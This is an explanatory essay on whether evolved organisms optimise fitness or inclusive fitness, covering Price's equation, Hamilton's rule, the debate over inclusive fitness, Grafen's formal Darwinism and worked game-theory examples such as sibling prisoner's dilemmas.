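# Whether evolved agents optimise inclusive fitness, and what intelligence changes

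## What does it mean to say that an evolved agent optimises something?

Evolutionary biologists often describe animals and plants as if each were trying to maximise something, usually its fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to contribute to later generations compared with others in its population. For social species, biologists use a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Describing organisms as maximisers has been productive, but biologists and philosophers still disagree about how literally to take it. The answer bears on what people and other animals want, whether more intelligent creatures pursue reproduction more effectively and, more recently, what goals trained AI systems may end up with.

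A person eating a slice of cake might be said to optimise several things. She would probably say that she likes the taste, a physiologist might point to the energy in the sugar, and an evolutionary biologist might add that a liking for sweet food helped her ancestors to survive and have children. Some evidence supports the biologist's answer. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025) note that most newborn mammals, including humans, already like sweetness, citing infants' facial expressions and sucking. They also give the usual evolutionary account, in which sugar was a quick and safe source of energy. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (2006) adds that sweet things are rarely poisonous. Antifreeze is an exception, and it causes a large share of accidental poisoning deaths in dogs, which drink it because of the same liking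 for sweetness that led their ancestors to food.

Refined sugar is a milder example of the same problem. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), a strong preference for sweetness was useful when food was scarce but now leads people to overeat, with obesity and diabetes among the results. Taste, calories and offspring were once fairly reliably correlated. The correlation is now weaker, so when we say that the eater is optimising, it matters which of them we mean.

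### Selection, fitness and adaptation

A gene here means a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein, and its variants are called alleles. A trait is any feature of an organism, such as leaf shape, height or a behaviour like seeking out ripe fruit. Natural selection happens when organisms differ in a trait, offspring inherit part of the difference, and the difference affects how many offspring the organisms leave.

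People differ in how much they like sugar, and some dislike sweetness more the stronger it gets. The studies that Armitage and colleagues review attribute between 27 and 49 per cent of the variation in liking for sugar solutions to genetic differences.

Suppose that one person in ten carries an allele that strengthens the liking, and that carriers eat more fruit and so leave 5 per cent more surviving children than non-carriers. For simplicity, suppose also that each child has one parent and inherits that parent's allele. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 5 per cent each generation. It starts at 1 to 9 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 45 generations, although nobody wants the allele to spread or knows that it exists.

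The general form of this calculation comes from the population geneticist George Price. As Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, presents it, the change that natural selection makes to the average value of a heritable character is a covariance:

ΔE(g) = cov(w, g)

Here g is the heritable part of the character and w is relative fitness, an individual's fitness divided by the population average. In the example, g is 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is about 0.0045, so the carriers' share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.45 per cent in one generation. If heritable differences are not associated with fitness, the covariance is zero and selection does not change the average of g.

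Fitness here means expected reproductive success, so a liking for fruit is not a disadvantage just because lightning kills one carrier at the age of ten, before she has children. Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), by the philosopher Samir Okasha, quotes Okasha's definition of adaptations as "traits that confer a fitness advantage and have evolved for that reason". By this definition, a trait that spread by chance is not an adaptation, even if it is useful today.

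### Three claims behind one word

People who say that evolution "optimises", or that organisms do, may be making any of these claims:

1. Natural selection increases some quantity in a population.
2. Organisms behave as if they were maximising some quantity.
3. Organisms represent that quantity and choose their actions by it.

It is easy to slide from one to the next, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

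The best-known support for the idea that selection increases some quantity is the geneticist R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection". If fitness replaces g in Price's equation, the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can't be negative, selection's own contribution to the change in average fitness is never negative. Mean fitness can still fall, although for decades many biologists took the theorem to mean that populations grow steadily fitter. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* (2023) describes later work that found such declines, caused either by recombination reshuffling genes at several sites or by a trait's payoff depending on how common the trait is.

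Gardner explains the point with selfishness, which made-up numbers can illustrate. Suppose that an individual in a wholly selfless population leaves five offspring. Being selfish adds one offspring to an individual's own total, but as selfishness goes from absent to universal, everyone loses three through their neighbours' behaviour. At every stage a selfish individual leaves one more offspring than a selfless neighbour, so selfishness spreads, and the average drops from five to three. Fisher's theorem still holds because it covers only the direct effect of selection and counts the harm from neighbours as a deteriorating environment. Gardner thinks this partial result is the one worth having, since it shows that selection adapts the individual, not the species. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem, but it means that "selection increases fitness" does not predict how a population's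 measured fitness will change from one generation to the next.

The selfish population is still a good case of as-if maximisation. Each individual behaves as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, while the average number of offspring falls. Biologists describe almost all living things this way. In an example Wilson takes from Okasha, they treat a cactus as an agent with the goal of surviving and its spines as a strategy against animals that would eat it. Okasha defends much of this talk about organisms, but he is more suspicious of treating natural selection itself as an agent with a goal. He also finds no general theoretical proof that selection maximises fitness, so the as-if description needs evidence from actual organisms.

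Even defenders of the as-if description don't claim that it is exact. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) calls it an "incredibly useful approximation". Gardner distinguishes the modest view that selection gives organisms an apparent purpose from the view that they are perfectly optimal, which he regards as trivially false. Researchers still assume optimality when they build models because the assumption yields predictions, and a badly wrong prediction usually means that they have left out something important about the animal. The success of optimality models is therefore evidence that the as-if description is a good research tool, but much weaker evidence about what, if anything, goes on in the animal's head.

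### A seedling that bends towards the light

As-if maximisation does not require a represented goal. For example, a seedling on a windowsill grows towards the window. *Phytochrome A Mediates Blue-Light Enhancement of Second-Positive Phototropism in Arabidopsis* (2016), a paper on a cress-like plant widely used in laboratories, describes this in as-if terms, saying that the bending of shoots "serves to optimize light capture" where light is low. The description fits, because Matton, Oskam and Pierik (2026) report in *Plant movements* that bending is one of a group of responses to shade that can raise a plant's fitness in natural vegetation.

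Botanists also describe how the bending happens. Blue light arrives from one side, and the stem scatters and absorbs some of it, so the near side gets more than the far side. Light-sensitive proteins called phototropins are therefore more active on the near side. This difference affects the proteins that transport auxin, a growth hormone, and auxin builds up on the far side. There it activates pumps that make the cell walls more acidic, which helps other proteins loosen the walls. Water pressure then stretches the cells, so the shaded side lengthens more than the lit side and the seedling bends towards the window. Some details remain unsettled, such as which layers of cells start the expansion, but no known step compares bending with staying upright or represents seeds or descendants.

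The philosopher Philippa Foot made the same point about honeysuckle, in a passage that Woodford (2016) discusses in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*. She wrote that plants grow upwards in order to reach the light, but that it would be fanciful to say the honeysuckle is trying to do so. The fact that growing upwards serves a purpose does not mean that the plant has a purpose.

The plant may represent something, since its auxin gradient carries information about where the light is. Some researchers restrict representation to organisms with nervous systems, while others think this is too strict. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes this disagreement and leaves it open. But even if the gradient counts as a representation, information about the direction of light is not a represented goal, which is an outcome that an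 agent's own decision process encodes and uses to choose between actions. A person who picks the brighter of two flats has a goal of that kind. Nothing in the seedling's behaviour requires one, and even a represented goal of reaching light would not be a goal of leaving descendants.

An agent can also represent the goal of maximising fitness without behaving as a fitness-maximiser would. A man could resolve to have as many descendants as possible, think about little else, and choose so badly that he has none.

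Taking as-if language literally has misled biologists. They once thought that worker honeybees existed to serve the queen and raise her young. According to Bourrat and Barron, this view obscured a more complicated arrangement in which the workers collectively control the queen.

### Why a behaviour evolved and how it works

Much of the confusion comes from the word "why", because a "why" question can have two kinds of answer. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler on his property in New Hampshire had left for the south on the night of 25 August. What he called a proximate answer describes the mechanisms in the bird that set it flying. His ultimate answer was that the warbler's ancestors inherited the same tendency and reproduced successfully. As Woodford reads him, Mayr thought that neither answer requires the bird to have a goal, least of all fitness.

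The ethologist Niko Tinbergen later divided the field into four questions. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) sorts them into two proximate and two evolutionary ones. For the woman with the cake, the proximate questions are how her tongue and brain make sugar pleasant, and how the liking developed from infancy onwards. The evolutionary questions are where the trait came from (newborns of most mammals share it, so it probably predates our species) and how it affected reproduction. Answers to different questions do not compete. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) argues that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both kinds of explanation.

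The word "ultimate" is still unfortunate. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013), in *More on how and why*, complain that it lumps together a trait's function and its history, and Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping it as ambiguous. The word also wrongly suggests a deeper motive, as if the woman "ultimately" wanted grandchildren and the cake were a means to them. The evolutionary explanation is about what happened to her ancestors, and it would be just as true if she had decided never to have children.

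Some biologists hold that organisms really have purposes. Woodford calls this position Darwinian teleological realism ("teleological" means having to do with purposes) and takes Alan Grafen, a theorist who models natural selection as a process of optimisation, as a leading example. On this view, selection shapes all of an organism's parts to promote reproductive success, which makes reproductive success the organism's real goal. Woodford disagrees, and doubts that evolutionary biology can determine an organism's ultimate aim. The realists allow that an organism may have such a purpose without being aware of it, so even if they are right, we would still need to study an animal's psychology to find out what it represents and how it chooses.

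The goal we attribute to an agent also depends on the timescale we choose. Bourrat and Barron observe that it is equally legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey and that its goal is to produce offspring. During a chase, only the first seems a plausible guide to what the cheetah will do in the next ten seconds.

### Intelligence

A cheetah plans more than a seedling does, and a person plans more than a cheetah. Whether that brings the person closer to maximising fitness depends partly on what intelligence is. *Mind Everywhere* (2026), which defends talk of goals even for groups of cells, follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. On that definition, intelligence comes in degrees, and its lowest forms need only persistence and some flexibility. A more demanding definition, the ability to model the world,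 learn and plan across many situations, is useful for comparing people with other animals.

Neither definition specifies a goal. A chemist who understands sugar can use that knowledge to sell more soft drinks or to manage her own diabetes, and she is equally intelligent either way. If the definition of intelligence included pursuing reproduction, more intelligent agents would pursue it more by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. Defining intelligence without reference to reproduction does not show that the two are unrelated, since intelligence evolved and may have spread because it helped its bearers to reproduce.

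Two questions remain: whether we can infer the target of an agent's behaviour from its evolutionary history, and whether greater intelligence makes the agent pursue that target more fully. A yes to one would not settle the other. A biologist might reconstruct how the taste for sugar spread and still not know whether more intelligent people would use their extra foresight to have more children, stay healthy or find tastier food.

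## What is inclusive fitness, and how is it calculated?

A worker ant feeds and defends the queen's young and has few or no offspring of her own. The evolution of her behaviour is hard to explain if selection spreads traits that raise their bearers' fitness. Darwin thought ants posed the most important challenge to his theory. According to *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010), he concluded that selection acts on the whole colony, and he compared the workers to a tasty vegetable and the queen to the plant that produced it. A gardener who eats the vegetable can still breed for flavour by sowing seed from the same stock.

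Biologists call a behaviour altruistic if it benefits others but harms the actor. Kramer and Meunier (2016) point out in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* that selection should remove such behaviour, yet organisms from microbes to insects cooperate.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed what became the standard answer. An altruist's relatives are more likely than other members of the population to carry the allele that makes her help, so the allele can spread through the extra offspring that they have. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours a costly helpful act when

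rb > c

Selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, c is the number the actor loses, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is one half for full siblings, so a sibling must gain more than twice what the actor loses. For first cousins it is one eighth, so a cousin must gain more than eight times what the actor loses.

### Relatedness

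Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. Two human strangers therefore have an r of about zero, even though they have almost all their DNA in common.

Suppose that one person in ten carries an allele for helping and, for simplicity, that each person inherits this allele or its alternative from just one parent. Half the time, two full siblings inherit from the same parent, so either both carry the allele or neither does. The other half of the time, they inherit from different parents, and the sibling has the same 10 per cent chance of carrying it as anyone else. A carrier's sibling therefore has a 55 per cent chance of carrying the allele, and a non-carrier's sibling has a 5 per cent chance. The difference, one half, is their relatedness, r. If nine people in ten carried the allele, the chances would be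 95 and 45 per cent, and r would still be one half.

Relatedness is r = cov(p, q)/var(p), where p is an individual's genetic tendency to help and q is its partner's. The formula does not require the two to be family. Kramer and Meunier note that Hamilton first defined relatedness by shared ancestry but soon realised that genetic similarity from other causes also counts. A "greenbeard" gene, for instance, would give its bearers a visible mark and make them help others with that mark.

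Kramer and Meunier illustrate the rule with organisms that live in pairs. Each organism would leave three offspring without help, and an altruist gives up one of its own so that its partner can have four more. If both partners are altruists, they therefore leave six offspring each, compared with three each if neither is. In a mixed pair, the altruist leaves two and the non-altruist seven.

Suppose half the population are altruists. If pairs form at random, altruists average four offspring and non-altruists average five, so altruism declines. If r is one half, three quarters of altruists and one quarter of non-altruists have altruistic partners. Altruists then average five offspring and non-altruists average four. This difference of one offspring equals rb − c, even though the altruist in every mixed pair still has fewer offspring than its partner.

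### Stripping and double counting

Inclusive fitness, as Hamilton defined it, is a property of an individual, whereas Hamilton's rule concerns the spread of a trait. In the passage that Wild and West quote, Hamilton starts with the number of adult offspring an individual actually produces and imagines it "first stripped and then augmented in a certain way". He strips out the effects of the individual's social environment, such as offspring it had only because a neighbour helped. He then adds the individual's own effects on its neighbours' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

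Stripping can seem perverse, since the offspring in question really are the individual's own. To see why it is needed, take an allele that makes its carriers give up one offspring so that their full siblings can have 1.5 more between them. The effect on a carrier's inclusive fitness is

0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25

so selection disfavours the act. But a carrier's siblings often carry the allele too, and they help her. On average she gains 0.75 offspring through this more than a non-carrier does. Someone who credits her with that help as well as the help she gives will calculate

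0.75 − 1 + 0.75 = +0.5

which is b − c, and conclude wrongly that the allele will spread.

Counting offspring shows which sum is right. If half the population carry the allele and everyone would otherwise leave three offspring, carriers leave 3 − 1 + (0.75 × 1.5) = 3.125 and non-carriers leave 3 + (0.25 × 1.5) = 3.375, so carriers leave 0.25 fewer. This count uses neighbour-modulated fitness, which includes the help an individual receives and leaves out the help it gives. Inclusive fitness includes the help an individual gives and leaves out the help it receives, and it produces the same answer. Adding the two together would count the same offspring twice.

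In Hamilton's method, help counts towards the inclusive fitness of the individual who gives it. Counting it towards the recipient's is an easy mistake to make. Wild and West find this mistake in the definition of inclusive fitness in *Sociobiology*, the entomologist E. O. Wilson's 1975 textbook. They also warn against it in studies of species whose young delay breeding to help at a relative's nest. A young helper may later have helpers of her own, and researchers can wrongly include their help among the benefits of her having helped.

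Biologists disagree about how much of the effect of others' help to remove when calculating an individual's inclusive fitness. Imagine a species in which one member of each pair breeds, can do so only with the other's help, and has two offspring. The first to arrive chooses its role. If we removed every offspring that depended on help, breeding would be worth nothing and helping would be worth 2r, where r is the partners' relatedness, so the first to arrive should help. Fromhage and Jennions used this absurd result to argue for a different measure, which they call folk inclusive fitness. Wild and West reply that Hamilton's definition removes only the effect of help that makes an individual's surroundings differ from the population average. Every breeder in this species has a helper, so its two offspring still count. An individual that switches from breeding to helping therefore loses two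 offspring and gains 2r, which is a net loss unless the partners are clones.

This reply deals with the example but relies on a particular reading of Hamilton. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) takes the original definition to cover everything an individual's behaviour causes, so the larvae in an ant colony count towards the inclusive fitness of the workers who rear them, not that of the queen. Wild and West instead ask what would change if one individual behaved slightly differently from the rest. Their version is easier to defend, but it is less like a tally that a naturalist could make by watching one animal.

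### The rule as a regression

The modern form of Hamilton's rule comes from Price's equation, in which selection changes the average of a trait according to its covariance with fitness. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* (2016) sets out the derivation. It begins by fitting a linear regression to the number of offspring, w, that each individual leaves:

w = α − cp + bq + e

Here α is a baseline and e is whatever the fit leaves unexplained. The cost c is how many fewer offspring go with a higher p when we compare individuals whose partners are alike. The benefit b is how many more go with a higher q when we compare individuals who are themselves alike. If we put this into Price's equation and ignore mutation and biased inheritance, we get

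change in average p = (rb − c) × var(p) / average w

In the pairs example, this is 1 × 0.25 / 4.5, so the share of altruists rises from 50 to about 55.6 per cent. Because the variance and the average number of offspring are both positive, the average tendency to help rises exactly when rb > c.

We can fit a straight line to almost any data, so the rule in this form holds however complicated the interactions are. But that generality makes it nearly a tautology. Birch compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if she wins more than 269 electoral votes. A breakdown by state tells us a good deal about a result but can't predict it, since nobody has the breakdown until the votes are in. Similarly, biologists who fit the regression already know how the trait changed over the generation, as Allen (2025) explains in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*.

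The coefficients b and c also don't necessarily measure causal effects. Birch discusses an imaginary "hanger-on" trait that makes its bearers seek out the company of individuals with high fitness. Individuals with hanger-on partners therefore tend to have many offspring, so b is positive even though hangers-on don't help anyone. Wild and West accept that a regression can't establish causation. They assume from the start that the behaviour affects reproduction, and use the coefficients to describe how much.

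### The dispute over generality

For decades, inclusive fitness was the main theoretical explanation of eusociality, in which some members of a colony give up much of their own reproduction to raise others' offspring, as in ants and termites. Early support came from the genetics of ants, bees and wasps. Their unfertilised eggs become males, which makes relatedness three quarters between full sisters but only one half between mother and daughter, so a female seemed to pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by raising daughters. Nowak and colleagues argue that this evidence no longer holds. Termites are eusocial without this genetic system, and biologists have since found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole rats that also lack it. Roughly 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their close relatives have it, but none is eusocial. Nowak and colleagues think the crucial factor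 was a defensible nest within reach of food.

Their paper also attacks the theory itself, declaring that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". They argue that inclusive fitness exists only when selection is weak, the effects of different individuals' acts simply add up, and the population has one of a few special structures. Even then, they say, it gives the same answer as ordinary population genetics. The paper drew a fierce reaction. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, mentions a reply signed by 137 biologists and notes that E. O. Wilson, one of the paper's three authors, had once been among the theory's main proponents.

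Much of the argument about whether Hamilton's rule holds concerned what b and c stand for. Nowak and colleagues start from the immediate pay-offs of an act and find that cooperation spreads when some quantity exceeds c/b, but this quantity is usually not relatedness. Defenders replied that Hamilton's b and c are effects on fitness over a whole life cycle. If a bird helps her sister raise four more chicks, and those chicks later compete with the helper's own for nest sites, the true benefit is smaller than four and the true cost is larger than the effort of helping.

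The defenders are right about what Hamilton's terms mean, but the critics still have a point. On the defenders' reading, a biologist can't work out b and c just by watching the act, and relatedness alone may be a poor guide to what will evolve. In one of Wild and West's own models, individuals who mix less are more closely related but cooperate less, because relatives compete with one another.

The same difficulty arose over eusociality. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, altered the 2010 model so that relatedness could vary, and in one version mixing workers between nests made eusociality harder to evolve. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution*, object that the altered model requires improbable amounts of worker or egg swapping. They ask why only a few of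 the thousands of species with the same family relatedness became eusocial, and they say relatedness cannot be the answer. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, respond that this is obvious from Hamilton's rule, since if r is the same everywhere, any difference must come from b and c. That seems correct, and it also means that comparing species with equal relatedness can't show that relatedness is unimportant.

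### When the effects do not add up

Birch agrees with the critics that Hamilton's definition needs strong assumptions. One is additivity, which means that an individual's reproductive success can be written as a sum of parts, each due to one actor. Another is that each part depends only on the actor's genes, not the recipient's. Alarm calls can break this second assumption. An animal that calls gives away its position to predators and may then benefit less from the calls of others, so the value of a call can depend on whether the recipient is also a caller.

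Synergy is another common exception. Suppose that r is one half and that a helper loses one offspring while its partner gains one, but that two partners who both help gain a further 0.8 each. When 10 per cent of the population are helpers, a helper has a 55 per cent chance of having a helpful partner. Selection then works against helping, because 0.5 + (0.55 × 0.8) = 0.94, which is less than the one offspring lost. When half the population are helpers, the chance is 75 per cent, the sum is 1.10 and helping spreads.

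The regression form gets the direction right both times, but only because its coefficients change. A straight-line fit gives a benefit of about 1.29 and a cost of 0.71 at 10 per cent, and 1.40 and 0.60 at 50 per cent. The act is the same in both populations, yet a biologist who measured b and c in the first would make the wrong prediction for the second.

In response to this problem, van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, derives a whole family of rules. Biologists choose a model of how behaviour affects fitness, which may include curves and interactions as well as straight lines, and each extra term brings its own benefit and its own measure of relatedness. For the example above, the rule is

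(r × 1) + (s × 0.8) > 1

where s is the chance that a helper's partner also helps. The benefits and the cost now stay fixed, and only s changes as helpers become more common.

Every rule in the family always gives the right direction of selection, even one that leaves out social behaviour and includes partners' effects in the cost. So the fact that the standard Hamilton's rule is always correct is no reason to prefer it. Van Veelen therefore considers it meaningless to test whether Hamilton's rule holds, and recommends finding out which model fits each trait. Allen welcomes the approach but observes that it still describes the outcome of selection without predicting it.

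Defenders of inclusive fitness also deal with synergy by assuming weak selection. Suppose that most animals give an alarm call half the time and a mutant calls 51 per cent of the time. The effects on the caller and its neighbours are proportional to the difference, 0.01. The synergy between two mutants depends on 0.01 × 0.01, which is a hundred times smaller, so we can ignore it as an approximation.

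Critics regard weak selection as a convenient assumption with little to support it. Birch answers that Hamilton had independent reasons to focus on small changes, which go back to Fisher's analogy with focusing a microscope. A tiny random turn of the knob has an even chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot. Later work by the geneticist H. Allen Orr found that larger mutations matter more when a population is still far from the optimum, so the analogy is not decisive. Weak selection is therefore a safer assumption about the refinement of an existing behaviour than about the origin of a new one. Eusociality is a hard case because Nowak and Allen think it can begin with a single mutation that keeps some offspring at the nest, whereas Wild and West expect that termite castes evolved through many small steps.

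### Prediction and usefulness

Everyone in this dispute can accept that the regression form correctly describes a generation that has already reproduced. They disagree about whether biologists can predict selection by working out b and c in advance. Nowak and Allen say that such calculations are usually impossible and sometimes give the wrong direction of selection. Wild and West say that these calculations work well under weak selection, even with synergy.

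One example is offspring deciding whether to leave a crowded birthplace, when leaving carries a risk of death. If none yet leave, a slight tendency to do so changes inclusive fitness in proportion to relatedness, r, minus that risk, because a departing offspring frees a place for its relatives. Selection should therefore favour some departures at a 30 per cent risk if r is above 0.3. This prediction could turn out to be false, because it comes from a model of the life cycle and not from a regression on the results.

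Researchers disagree about whether the rule is useful. Nowak and colleagues call inclusive fitness an unnecessary detour, since population genetics gives the same answers. Birch defends the regression form as a way of organising explanations. For example, if helping becomes more common in a bird species even though it reduces the helper's lifetime number of offspring, a biologist using the rule would look for benefits to relatives, or else for a process other than selection between individuals, such as chance. If helpers have more offspring over their lives, perhaps because they inherit the nest, benefits to relatives aren't needed to explain the helping. This way of sorting explanations is useful even though it predicts nothing, and a detailed model of one species would not provide it.

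Biologists can also describe the same facts in terms of selection between and within groups. In the example of the pairs, two altruists leave twelve offspring between them, a mixed pair nine and two non-altruists six. In this description, selection between pairs favours altruism, while selection within mixed pairs opposes it. Kramer and Meunier report that most biologists consider this description mathematically equivalent to Hamilton's, though a growing number disagree. Birch's main reservation is that Price's version needs separate groups, whereas Hamilton's rule also covers plants spread across a hillside, each with a slightly different set of neighbours.

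## Do organisms act as if they maximised inclusive fitness?

Hamilton's rule identifies which of two variants, such as an allele for helping and one for not helping, selection currently favours. Maximising is more demanding, because an organism would have to behave as if it had compared all its options and picked the one with the highest inclusive fitness.

Selection can have a clear direction without producing organisms that act as if they maximised inclusive fitness. One copy of the sickle-cell allele gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both alleles in the population. On average, half the children of two carriers inherit two copies or none, so many people lack the fittest combination even after the allele frequencies stop changing.

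Organisms can also behave like maximisers while the average number of offspring falls, as in the earlier example of selfishness. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) points to a standard game with the same result.

### A prisoner's dilemma

Suppose animals meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator leaves none.

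A defector has five offspring instead of three if its partner cooperates, and one instead of none if its partner defects. If a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators average 3x offspring and defectors average 1 + 4x, so defectors always do better. Once a defector appears in a population of cooperators, defection spreads until everyone defects, and the average number of offspring falls from three to one.

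Selection has therefore cut the average by two thirds. But each individual is now making its best reply to the others, because a lone cooperator among defectors would leave no offspring. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. An organism that interacts with others can be a maximiser in the sense that it does as well as it can, given what the others do.

When partners are unrelated, the maximand (the quantity that the organism seems to maximise) is its own number of offspring. When they are related, the maximand is less obvious. The regression form of Hamilton's rule always gives the right direction of selection, but Paternotte reports Okasha's objection that the conditions for altruism to evolve are a separate matter from an individual's apparent goal. The regression's costs and benefits can depend on how many of an animal's partners are altruists, which the animal can't change by acting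 differently.

### Grafen's formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project is the most ambitious attempt to prove that selection produces maximisers. It connects the mathematics of changing gene frequencies with the mathematics of an agent choosing the best option from a set.

Suppose birds can lay clutches of different sizes, and one size gives the highest fitness. If every bird lays the best number of eggs, selection doesn't change gene frequencies, and no available alternative would spread. If every bird lays the same wrong number, selection doesn't change gene frequencies either, but an allele for a better number would spread if it arose. If the birds differ, alleles associated with more successful clutches become more common. Grafen also proves the converse of the first case, that if selection isn't changing gene frequencies and no possible alternative would spread, every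 bird is laying the best number.

That last link is the important one because it goes from genetics to organisms that look like maximisers. But it doesn't show that real populations meet its conditions. The sickle-cell population doesn't meet them, since an allele that gave the same protection without the disease would spread. Paternotte also points out that Grafen can prove these links without saying what the maximand is. The links are more like requirements that any maximand has to satisfy.

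In 2006 Grafen extended the project to social behaviour and derived inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised, assuming that the effects of different individuals on someone's fitness add up. According to Paternotte, a reply titled *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* (2014) shows that many different quantities could be maximised in social settings. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull add in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (2015) that Grafen tests whether a mutant would spread by looking only at the generation in which it first appears. One generation can be too short when relatives interact, because the mutant's descendants may later live beside one another and affect each other's success.

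So Grafen's result gives biologists a reason to expect organisms to act as if they maximised inclusive fitness where effects on fitness add up and selection can make no further improvements, but it does not establish how often those conditions hold.

### Siblings in the same dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma above, effects are not additive. An animal that cooperates has one fewer offspring than if it had defected when its partner defects, but two fewer when its partner cooperates. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, study games of this kind. They work out which behaviour selection favours, then look for a quantity that a rational agent would maximise by choosing the same behaviour.

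Suppose the partners are full siblings, and one allele makes its carriers always cooperate while the alternative makes them always defect. Cooperators now average 1.5 + 1.5x offspring and defectors average 1 + 2x. Cooperators average more offspring for every x below one, so cooperation spreads until everyone cooperates.

An agent that tries to maximise its own offspring plus half its sibling's would defect if its sibling cooperated, because defecting scores 5 + 0 = 5 and cooperating scores 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. So the cooperators that selection has produced don't behave like agents of this kind.

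Okasha and Martens find a better match in a formula that Grafen published in 1979. It averages the payoff that the agent actually gets and the payoff that it would get if its partner did the same as it does, with relatedness as the weight on the second. For full siblings, the scores are:

| | Sibling cooperates | Sibling defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

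An agent using these scores never does worse by cooperating. The formula also works when effects are additive, and Paternotte shows it works for every symmetric game with two players and two options. Oddly, the formula gives no weight to the sibling's offspring. The agent cooperates as if it thought its sibling would probably do the same.

Paternotte argues that the match fails when there are three options. In his example, animals can cooperate fully, partly or not at all. Two full cooperators get four each, while an animal that cooperates less with a fully cooperative partner gets at most three. An agent using Grafen's formula would therefore always answer full cooperation with full cooperation, whereas Paternotte says that the evolutionary stability of full cooperation depends on relatedness. His own calculations don't seem to support that claim. Full cooperators do best once they make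 up more than a third of the population if relatedness is one quarter, or more than half if it is zero. Relatedness affects how easily full cooperation gets started, but full cooperation is stable once it is common in both cases. The example therefore doesn't show that the formula fails with three options, though it may fail in other games of this kind.

The answer also depends on how genes affect behaviour, which is a more serious complication. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, object to treating cooperation as all or nothing. Many animals cooperate on some occasions and not on others, and a mutation may change only how often they do.

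This makes a large difference to the siblings. In a population that always cooperates, a mutant that cooperates half the time averages 3.125 offspring, compared with three for everyone else, so it spreads. Selection stops changing the rate of cooperation once animals cooperate two thirds of the time. At that point, an agent that counts its own offspring plus half its sibling's scores about 3.83 whether it cooperates or defects. It has no reason to change, so it matches the population's behaviour, which it failed to do in the all-or-nothing case.

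According to Levin and Grafen, this happens because siblings that share a small behavioural difference will rarely express it on the same occasion, so each animal can treat its sibling's behaviour as fixed. They deny that this agent's total is inclusive fitness, since it double counts help between siblings. But when the sibling's behaviour is fixed, the agent's choice changes the total and inclusive fitness by the same amount.

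Levin and Grafen think that gradual differences are normal in populations near equilibrium, and that all-or-nothing behaviour is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene more often controls a trait. If they are right, the failures that Okasha and Martens found are real but may be uncommon in the animals that most behavioural biologists study. Whether they are right depends on the genetics of behaviour, which biologists rarely know.

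### When relatives are also rivals

Animals that stay near their relatives often compete with them for food or nest sites. Lehmann and colleagues model this with a large population divided into small patches. Some young stay where they were born, others move to another patch, and all compete for a limited number of places. The researchers identify strategies that no mutant can invade and ask what goal would make those strategies best replies.

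They try two natural candidates: the individual's own fitness plus its neighbours' fitness weighted by relatedness, and a goal resembling Grafen's 1979 formula. Neither matches what selection favours in general, because a mutant's success depends on how its descendants fare over many generations, and selection affects how many of those descendants live side by side. If a mutation makes its carriers better at holding on to places in their patch, later carriers will have more neighbours with the same mutation. No individual goal with fixed weights for relatives can account for this.

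Under weak selection, the effect becomes small enough to ignore, and Lehmann and colleagues do find a goal that works. For patches with two adults, it is

(1 − r) × (own payoff − λ × neighbour's payoff) + r(1 − λ) × (payoff if both did the same)

Here a payoff is a small effect on fecundity or survival, and λ measures, from 0 to 1, how far neighbours compete with each other rather than with the wider population. The individual's own payoff is the selfish part. The neighbour's payoff counts negatively because the neighbour's offspring compete with the individual's own. The researchers call the last part "Kantian", after Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. This part arises because relatives often inherit the same strategy.

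In the prisoner's dilemma, rivalry can make defecting the better choice. Suppose half the young migrate and one adult in each patch dies at a time, which makes r one third and λ one seventh. Without rivalry, an animal with a defecting neighbour would score 1 whether it cooperated or defected. But cooperating gives the neighbour a payoff of 5, while defecting gives it 1. With rivalry included, cooperating scores about 0.38 and defecting about 0.86, so the animal should defect. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule, whose costs and benefits already include competition between relatives.

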